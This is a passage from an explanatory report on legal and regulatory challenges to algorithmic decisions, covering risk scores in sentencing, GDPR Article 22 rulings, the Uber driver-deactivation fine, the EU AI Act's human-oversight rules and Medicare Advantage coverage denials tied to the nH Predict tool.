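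The difference between the two results is uncomfortable, since prison is usually a greater loss than a job. The results differ partly because the usual rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. But the main difference between the cases is that the Houston district had written its reliance on the scores into policy, while a judge can mention a score and later say that it made no difference.

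### From a group to one person

Loomis's objection to group data is much older than software. Philosophers often discuss it using an imaginary prison yard, where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell which one is innocent. If prosecutors charge one of the 100 prisoners, Jones, he is 99% likely to be guilty. Most people still think a court should not convict him, although they would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right less than 99% of the time.

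Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, examines several explanations for this. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that the witness would probably not have named Jones if Jones had stood aside, but the 99% figure would still count against him. They also argue that convicting on such figures weakens the incentive to obey the law, because a prisoner in the yard will be found guilty whatever he does. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner thinks that a court wrongs an innocent person if its only answer is that some verdicts are bound to be wrong.

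The same reasoning can apply to loans or benefits. If people deserve a loan when they would repay it, a lender who refuses an applicant is treating them as someone who would not repay. The default rate among similar people may make that a good bet, but it does not establish that this applicant would default.

Chiao replies that there is always a reason to want more accurate decisions, even if other values sometimes outweigh it. Evidence about individuals relies on generalisations too, since we trust eyewitnesses because people are usually good at recognising and remembering what they saw. A judge who refuses bail to someone because they are unemployed and use drugs is generalising as much as a risk model does, usually without having tested the generalisation. Chiao would therefore compare the errors each method makes over many cases. Convicting everyone in the yard would produce one wrongful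 conviction, while acquitting everyone would free 99 attackers.

Insisting on individual proof can also hurt the weaker side. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row presented statistics suggesting that Georgia imposed the death penalty far more often when the victim was White. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim because he could not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

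Chiao's reply is more convincing for Loomis than for the teachers. Any estimate of Loomis's risk, whether a judge's or a model's, had to rely on generalisations because nobody can observe a future crime. (A sentence also punishes a past act, and other people's reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment he deserved.) A principal, however, can observe how well a teacher teaches.

The reply also depends on someone knowing the error rates. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own offenders, and Houston did not check its scores at all. An agency in that position may be using a method more accurate than human judgment, but it has no evidence of that.

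### A survey of 168 challenges

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined whether challenges to algorithms succeed more often when the challengers have access to evidence. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, and academic and press reports, and collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in areas including hiring, housing, policing and benefits. In each case, an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision, and someone formally challenged it.

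Stewart classed access as full if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and as partial if they had only outputs or could infer patterns. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a court victory or order, or a regulator's finding. Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 |
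| Partial | 56 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10 |

Challenges succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%) where people had any access, and in 1 of 11 (9%) where they had none. The one success without access involved a mass lockout from unemployment benefits in California, which the state reversed under political pressure. All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to the legal immunity US platforms have for users' content. Explanations made little difference. People with access won about as often whether or not they had received a good explanation, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

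These numbers do not show that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and companies facing damaging evidence tend to settle. Stewart was also the only coder. When Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the access ratings matched in 94% of them, but this does not test whether another coder would agree.

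The coding of the cases also raises doubts. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, so stronger cases were more likely to count as having access. Loomis is in the "none" group, although he had his scores and Stewart's definition of partial access includes individual risk scores. The paper's list of cases shows 13 failures without access, not ten, and in three of them Uber or Lyft drivers lost because their contracts sent them to private arbitration, not because they lacked evidence. Some of the successes, such as the audit of the hospital algorithm by Obermeyer and colleagues, were not lawsuits by affected people. The Houston case is missing, although the teachers won their settlement because they could not check the scores.

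The gap is too large for a few recoded cases to close, but it mostly describes which challenges get as far as a court or regulator. Stewart's account of how challenges fail is useful even without the numbers. There are five ways:

1. **Opacity.** Nobody tells the person why the decision went against them.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** The person gets a reason but cannot check whether it is true.
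3. **Evidence without a forum.** The person can show an error, but nobody has to hear the case.
4. **A forum without standards.** An appeal exists, but reviewers can decide as they like.
5. **Standards without remedies.** The person wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was.

Stewart thinks most laws and research deal with the first problem and neglect the second. The EU's highest court, for example, ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, but did not address whether people may test the system that produced it.

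### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing its inputs. Anyone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see the resulting scores, but not the code or the training data. Companies already offer some explanations of the form "you would have qualified with a higher income", but the proposal would let the person affected, rather than the company, choose which facts to vary.

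Suppose a woman earning $42,000 a year applies for a loan. The lender approves scores of 0.60 or more, and she gets 0.54. The lender's explanation is that she has too much debt and too short a credit history. Her record shows debt payments of $1,400 a month, or 40% of her income, but $500 of that is for a car loan that she has already paid off. She runs three tests, with these invented results:

| Change | New score |
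|---|---|
| Remove the car loan (payments fall to 26% of income) | 0.66 |
| Add two years to her credit history | 0.56 |
| Enter the same pay by the hour instead of by the year | 0.61 |

The first test shows that she would have been approved without the car loan. It does not prove that she has paid the loan off, so she still needs a letter from the car lender. The second shows that arguing about her credit history would not help. The third shows that the outcome depends on how she writes down the same income, which would be grounds for an appeal under Stewart's proposal. The lender would have to justify the difference, perhaps by arguing that people paid by the hour have less secure jobs, and a reviewer would decide whether that justification was good enough. A test that moved an applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for appeal. Stewart says this figure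 is illustrative and would need calibrating for each field.

Such a right would have helped Loomis more than the Houston teachers. He could have seen how much each of his 21 answers affected his score, but finding out whether COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin would have taken an audit. An error in anyone's data could affect a Houston teacher's score, and she could not find an error in someone else's data by changing only her own.

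The main objection is that people who can test a system might learn how to fool it. Stewart answers that 50 tests cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs, and that civil-rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without ill effects. But 50 tests might well be enough to work out a formula with four inputs, like the one that matched COMPAS. Knowing the formula wouldn't help anyone erase an arrest, but it could help someone committing benefit fraud decide what to report. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore allow testing only through licensed representatives or regulators. Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

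Stewart points to American credit reporting, where about 8 million disputes a year cost $5 to $10 each to handle, or $40–80 million a year in a country with 200 million credit users. But those disputes only require checking a record, while this proposal would also require companies to keep old versions of their models running. Stewart guesses from such comparisons that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. Many people would also need help thinking of useful tests, and Stewart suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded advisers.

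Vendors may object that test results reveal their secrets even if the code stays hidden. A hundred applicants working together would have 5,000 tests, which could be enough to copy a simple model, and Stewart relies on software to spot such coordination. Judge Smith's solution avoids this problem by letting the vendor keep its secrets while the agency stops using the scores to dismiss people. But the constitutional right to due process binds only public bodies, so private lenders and landlords would have to allow testing only if legislators passed new laws or if regulators and courts read that requirement into existing ones, such as credit reporting rules.

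## The European right to contest: credit scores and Uber drivers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts some automated decisions and gives people a right to contest them. It covers private companies, such as banks and taxi platforms, as well as government ministries, and it applies whether or not the software uses AI.

### What Article 22 restricts

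Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

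A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that if a bank's computer refuses a mortgage, for example, the customer must be able to ask an employee to reconsider. If no exception applies, the company may not make the decision by software alone, even if it offers an appeal afterwards.

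Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by hiring somebody to sign what the software decides. European regulators have tried to close this gap. Gellert and colleagues note that the regulators' guidance treats a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. But applying this guidance requires finding out what the employees actually do.

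### When a credit score is itself the decision

The law was also unclear about decisions split between two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use to estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

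On that view, nobody owed OQ an explanation of the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had made no decision. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

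1. **There must be a decision.** The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
2. **It must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, which is profiling in the GDPR's sense.
3. **It must have a significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore had that effect itself.

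A credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to contract with someone. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so a regulator can act against a whole system without waiting for individual complaints. The Court left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring gave SCHUFA a valid exception.

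Whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how the lender uses it, which the agency does not control. Suppose that two lenders buy the same scores. One refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score below a cut-off, while the other asks those applicants for payslips and refuses 600. The score is an automated decision when the first lender uses it, but may not be when the second does. Applicants cannot see either refusal rate, so someone with a single refusal letter will struggle to prove that the lender drew strongly on the score. In OQ's case, a national court had already found that the lender did.

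### What explanation the scorer owes

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. An Austrian court had already held that the agency owed more information than it had given, but the responsible authority in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough.

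The Court said the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to that customer's data to reach that result, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome.

Suppose the agency tells the customer that they would have passed the check with three years at their current address instead of one. If the customer has lived there for five years, they now know which record is wrong and that the mistake changed the result. If the record is right, they have learned that moving house counts against people, but not whether people who move pay their bills less often. The ruling also lets the company choose which facts to vary, whereas Stewart proposes that the applicant choose.

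Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access when this would expose a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. Loomis's judges never saw the weights behind his score, whereas a European judge can see such weights even if the person scored cannot. The judge still needs the expertise to assess them.

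These rulings put most of the responsibility on the scorer, which needs a lawful exception, must explain the score, and must offer a way to contest it. The lender remains responsible for its own refusal, and if no person takes part in that refusal, Article 22 applies to the lender too. Reopening a refusal is harder because neither ruling requires a lender to reconsider the loan, though an agency that corrects someone's data must normally tell the companies that received it.

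Enforcement has continued since. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three examples. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

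### How courts judged Uber's human reviewers

Uber collected the data, ran the software and imposed the result, so nobody could dispute that it was responsible. The parties disagreed about whether people had taken part in the decisions.

The Amsterdam district court hears these cases because Uber's European headquarters are in the city. In March 2021 it considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only raised a signal and that an "Operational Risk team" made the decision. In Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and according to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers did not contest this one. The court concluded that the decisions were not fully automated and refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm.

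A ruling that month against Ola, Uber's smaller rival, was better for drivers. Ola's software deducted money when it classified a ride as invalid, and the court found the penalty significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision so that drivers could check whether the decision was correct. Gellert and colleagues believe no European court had recognised such a right before.

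In April 2021, the same court issued a judgment that seemed to contradict its earlier Uber ruling. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court classed dismissals of drivers in the UK as solely automated, gave Uber a week to restore their accounts, and awarded the drivers about €3,500 in costs. Uber had not defended that case. Within a few weeks, the court had therefore accepted Uber's unchallenged account of its process in one case and the drivers' in the other, without testing either.

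The Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested Uber's explanation in the case of four drivers and ruled on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber had told each driver that its decision was final and that it could not reactivate the account. The company relied on its risk team in Kraków. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary on a labour-research website, the court had no example or figures showing that the team had ever spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on that conversation. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's checks were much more than a symbolic act. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record kept by the EU's agency for working conditions, adds that the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to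 withhold the information needed to explain the decisions.

In 2021 the court accepted Uber's claim that a person had been involved because the drivers had not disputed it. Drivers are badly placed to dispute such a claim, since they never see the team at work. In 2023 the appeal court put the burden of proof on Uber, which had the staff records and the case files. If the team had really examined cases, Uber could easily have shown it.

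In a companion ruling on the same day, the court ordered Uber to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, according to WageIndicator. The district court later awarded two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalty payments because Uber had not explained their dismissals, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports. Uber had argued that explaining more would expose trade secrets.

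### The €825 million fine

The largest case began in France. Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. He had asked the company for the data it held about him and got refusals or incomplete answers, he told Swissinfo (*‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*). After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without giving a reason. He worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps people obtain their data. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP).

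On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published the official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It gives two grounds for the fine: Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and it did not tell them enough about this.

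Uber used records of driving behaviour and customer ratings as evidence against drivers. Its systems checked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare and for trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension. Low ratings also led to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Comparing a rating with a threshold needs only ordinary software, and the regulators do not state in their summaries whether the fraud detection used AI.

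Both records are only indirect evidence of what Uber wanted to know. A detour can mean a dishonest driver or a closed road. "Without intending to complete" describes a state of mind, which a trip log doesn't record, just as Michigan's warrant list didn't record whether somebody was fleeing. A low rating can reflect rude service, heavy traffic or a passenger's prejudice. A person who spoke to the driver could sort out some of these cases, but the AP found that nobody did. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement: "There was no human assessment here." *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, gives the same reason, the "complete absence of human intervention", and notes that a blocked driver can no longer earn money from rides.

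One law firm describes the reasoning differently. Its article on Mondaq, *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, says that the AP required any review to be capable of changing the outcome and found that Uber's was not. A company breaks Article 22 whether it has no reviewers or has reviewers who cannot change the outcome, but it needs different evidence to defend itself in each case, so the appeal may depend on which finding the full decision contains. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an article by the compliance vendor Kaamel, reports that the AP had not yet published that decision.

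Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without a person's review. In these statements, Uber does not deny that software imposed the suspensions. Its remaining argument would be that a short suspension is not significant enough for Article 22, which is hard to argue when a full-time driver loses three days' pay. Letting drivers dispute a suspension afterwards is one of the safeguards required under an exception to Article 22, but it does not put a person into the original decision. Kaamel points out that the public summaries don't show whether Uber claimed an exception.

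The dispute over low ratings is about facts. The AP says that software permanently removed some drivers, and Uber says that it has never automated permanent removal. The 2023 appeal ruling suggests that records of who looked at each case, and what they looked at, would settle this. The ruling does not prove the AP right, because it concerned fraud accusations, not ratings.

Uber also says that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and one of the two grounds. The other ground was suspected fraud, and those suspensions may well have been far more numerous. European regulators calculate fines from a company's worldwide turnover, up to a maximum of 4%, and the AP did not base this fine on the number of drivers affected. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78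 billion. The fine was 1.85% of turnover.

None of this money goes to the drivers. The AP says that Uber has stopped the conduct, which changes the rule for drivers in general, but the fine does not restore anyone's account or repay lost earnings. PersonalData.IO told Reuters that it is preparing a class action for compensation. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet ruled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or was still being challenged by companies.

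### The rules around Article 22 are moving

The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most credit scoring, recruitment software and tools that monitor or dismiss workers. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 applies whether or not a decision is solely automated, so it covers the human-signed decisions that the GDPR's Article 22 misses.

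Article 86 gives people affected by such a decision a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation comes from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. This helps a refused borrower, who knows the bank but may never have heard of the company that scored them. However, the bank can explain only what its supplier has told it.

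Amendments the EU agreed in 2026 postponed Article 14 for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and kept the earlier date. But it depends on the rules about which systems are high-risk, which were also postponed, so anyone who invokes it before December 2027 can expect an argument over whether it applies yet.

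The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers stronger protection than Article 22. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review in writing, in principle within two weeks. Kaamel gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write this into national law. The directive has none of Article 22's exceptions, so a platform could not defend an automatic suspension by citing a contract or the worker's consent.

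Other changes would loosen the restriction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company would no longer be barred from automating a decision just because a person could have made it. In PPC Land's view, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. Uber could more easily have argued that it needed automatic suspensions to run its contracts with drivers, although it would still have had to offer drivers a way to contest them.

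Britain has already gone further. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies there may also automate significant decisions on the basis of their own "legitimate interests", which EU law does not accept for this purpose. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) cautions that Uber's process might not have been legal in the UK either. The main difference is timing. The EU generally requires a person to be involved before the decision takes effect, unless an exception applies, while in the UK it is more often enough to offer human review afterwards to those who ask.

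Many people will not ask for human intervention. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to it, PPC Land reports. Regulators can partly make up for this by investigating without a complaint. The European Data Protection Board has planned a coordinated action for 2027 in which national authorities will examine recruitment together. Recruitment is a good place to start, since applicants seldom learn that software rejected them.

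### What a reviewer can add

All these rules rely on a person who can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Suppose that a platform's software suspends 1,000 drivers for taking detours, and that 100 of them are innocent. If the reviewer sees only a name, the word "detour" and a fraud score, the innocent drivers look just like the guilty ones. A reviewer who clears 5% of the cases on instinct will clear about five innocent drivers and 45 guilty ones, leaving about 95 innocent drivers suspended. If the reviewer can see the map and the road closures, and can telephone the driver, the review might clear most of the 100. Whatever the software's error rate, a reviewer who has only its output has no new information about the driver.

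The reviewer also needs real authority to overrule the software. In March 2025 the AP consulted on guidance that would require reviewers to have this authority and to use it when a case calls for it. A firm can grant the authority on paper and still punish people for using it, for example by judging them on how many cases they clear in an hour.

Experiments suggest that people often follow an AI's recommendations even when they are free to disagree. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased one, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's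 Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

That second result raises doubts about Article 14, which relies on professionals like these. But both studies were experiments in which a wrong choice harmed nobody and no applicant could object. They also measured bias across many choices, and a reviewer who handles one file at a time can hardly notice such a pattern.

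Reviewers can do better in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who take calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A statistical tool gave them risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the detour reviewer, they had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds for thinking that a score did not fit.

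The immigration officers who overrode almost none of ICE's detention recommendations also had the person's file, and sometimes met the person. Information does not help reviewers much when their institution favors only one outcome.

A company can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Uber could have added cases to the Kraków team's queue in which it already knew the driver had done nothing wrong, and counted how many the team cleared. If the team cleared these drivers no more often than the others, its approval was no evidence that a driver had done something wrong. If it cleared most of them, Uber would have had the evidence the Court of Appeal asked for.

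## Appeals against automated coverage denials in US Medicare

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its patients have several outside reviewers besides courts and regulators, whereas Uber's drivers had none. Private insurers in Medicare reverse about four in five of the denials that patients or their doctors appeal. That figure is not an error rate for all denials, because it covers only those appealed.

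Medicare comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member, so an insurer keeps what it does not spend on treatment. Both use prior authorisation, which requires approval before a patient gets a treatment, but Medicare Advantage uses it far more.

### Who defines "medically necessary"

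By law, Medicare can pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". Federal officials define what this means for particular treatments in national coverage determinations, and regional contractors add local ones. These rules leave gaps, so insurers write their own more detailed criteria or buy them from commercial suppliers.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined how insurers apply such criteria. It describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a $112 walker. The insurer refused because the patient already had a cane, and its criteria allowed only one of these devices every five years. Medicare's own rule had no such limit, and a panel of doctors concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another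 insurer would not pay for a CT scan without an X-ray first, although Medicare has no general rule requiring other tests before a scan. The inspector general could not tell whether these refusals were allowed, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had not made clear when insurers could apply stricter criteria than Medicare's own.

In 2023 CMS tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage insurers, for coverage from 2024. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, insurers must now follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare and may use additional criteria only where Medicare's do not fully settle the matter. They must also decide each case on the patient's own medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.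 In February 2024 CMS told insurers how this applies to software. A program may predict how long a patient will need care, but the insurer may not end coverage on the prediction alone, and someone must reassess the patient first.

### The levels of appeal

When a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a request, the patient or doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it upholds the denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. The case can then go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that people with private plans in Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) or from the federal insurance marketplace do not get this automatic review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect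 of this review makes Medicare insurers examine their own denials more carefully.

Patients whose insurer stops paying for care they are already receiving follow a different route. They appeal first to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions, and can ask it to reconsider before appealing to the judge and then the council.

Patients who appealed a refusal to pay for a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term care after a hospital stay, typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *ICYMI*, a summary of the inspector general's findings by the nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL. Many stay in the hospital while they wait.

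### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over software in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much nursing or rehabilitation the patient will need after leaving hospital. If those past patients went home when their insurers stopped paying, the estimate partly reflects past coverage decisions, much as the hospital algorithm's cost predictions partly reflected access to care.

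Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT had reported an internal goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that goal applied to each patient rather than to an average, a 20-day projection would leave less than five hours of leeway.

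UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it "a guide" for families and care providers and said that decisions follow CMS's criteria and the member's plan.

Medicare patients must normally exhaust every level of appeal within the system before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota waived the requirement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). One reason was that patients who had to pay for care themselves or go without could suffer harm that no later payment would repair. Another was the allegation that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations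 were true. If UnitedHealth did act this way, no case could reach a court, and the company could lose individual appeals without changing its practice, as the Australian government did over Robodebt.

Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survive are contract claims. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say software made them. The trial will therefore concern who made the decisions, not whether they were right, which limits what the plaintiffs can see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The company can withhold the data, rules, source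 code and medical guidelines behind the software.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Humana faces a similar suit, and its lawyers called the two cases "nearly-identical" in *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Humana, 2025).

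### Four million denials a year

In 2024, the latest year for which KFF has full figures, doctors and patients sent Medicare Advantage insurers 52.8 million coverage requests, and the insurers denied 4.1 million of them in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials and left the other 3.6 million unappealed. They won about 380,000 of the appeals, at least in part.

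HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) separately covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers decided in June 2024, and gives higher rates at every stage.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 27.6% |
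| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 18% | 6.4% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 80.7% | 95% | 28.7% |

Traditional Medicare required approval for only a few kinds of service, such as some ambulance journeys and outpatient procedures, so its column is not directly comparable. KFF's figures for 2025 show that six large insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The insurers did not have to publish how many denials that 67% represents.

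Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance denied only 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member while UnitedHealth received one. Each therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

High denial rates don't show what nH Predict did. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. In a sworn statement in the Minnesota case, a UnitedHealth witness said that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. naviHealth denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing, where it does use nH Predict.

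### How many denials are wrong

Nationally, patients appeal about 12 of every 100 denials and win about 10 of those appeals. If every reversal corrected an error and the two denials the insurer upheld were right, then between 10% and 98% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 88 unappealed denials were wrong. The 83% overturn rate doesn't narrow this range, because it describes only the 12 appealed denials.

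The lawsuit against UnitedHealth has spread this confusion. Online posts say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", but HEALTH CARE un-covered points out that the figure is the alleged share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

The lower limit is not firm either, since a reversal does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. If a hospital forgets to send the therapist's notes, the insurer may deny the request and then approve it once the notes arrive. The patient was entitled to the care all along, but the denial was reasonable given what was in the file. If six of the ten reversals happened this way, only four show that a reviewer misjudged the evidence.

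AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says that missing information is a frequent cause of reversals, according to Connole's *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (2026). That is plausible, but insurers sometimes already have the information they treat as missing. The inspector general's 2022 report describes an insurer that refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence because it wanted records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, even though it already had them.

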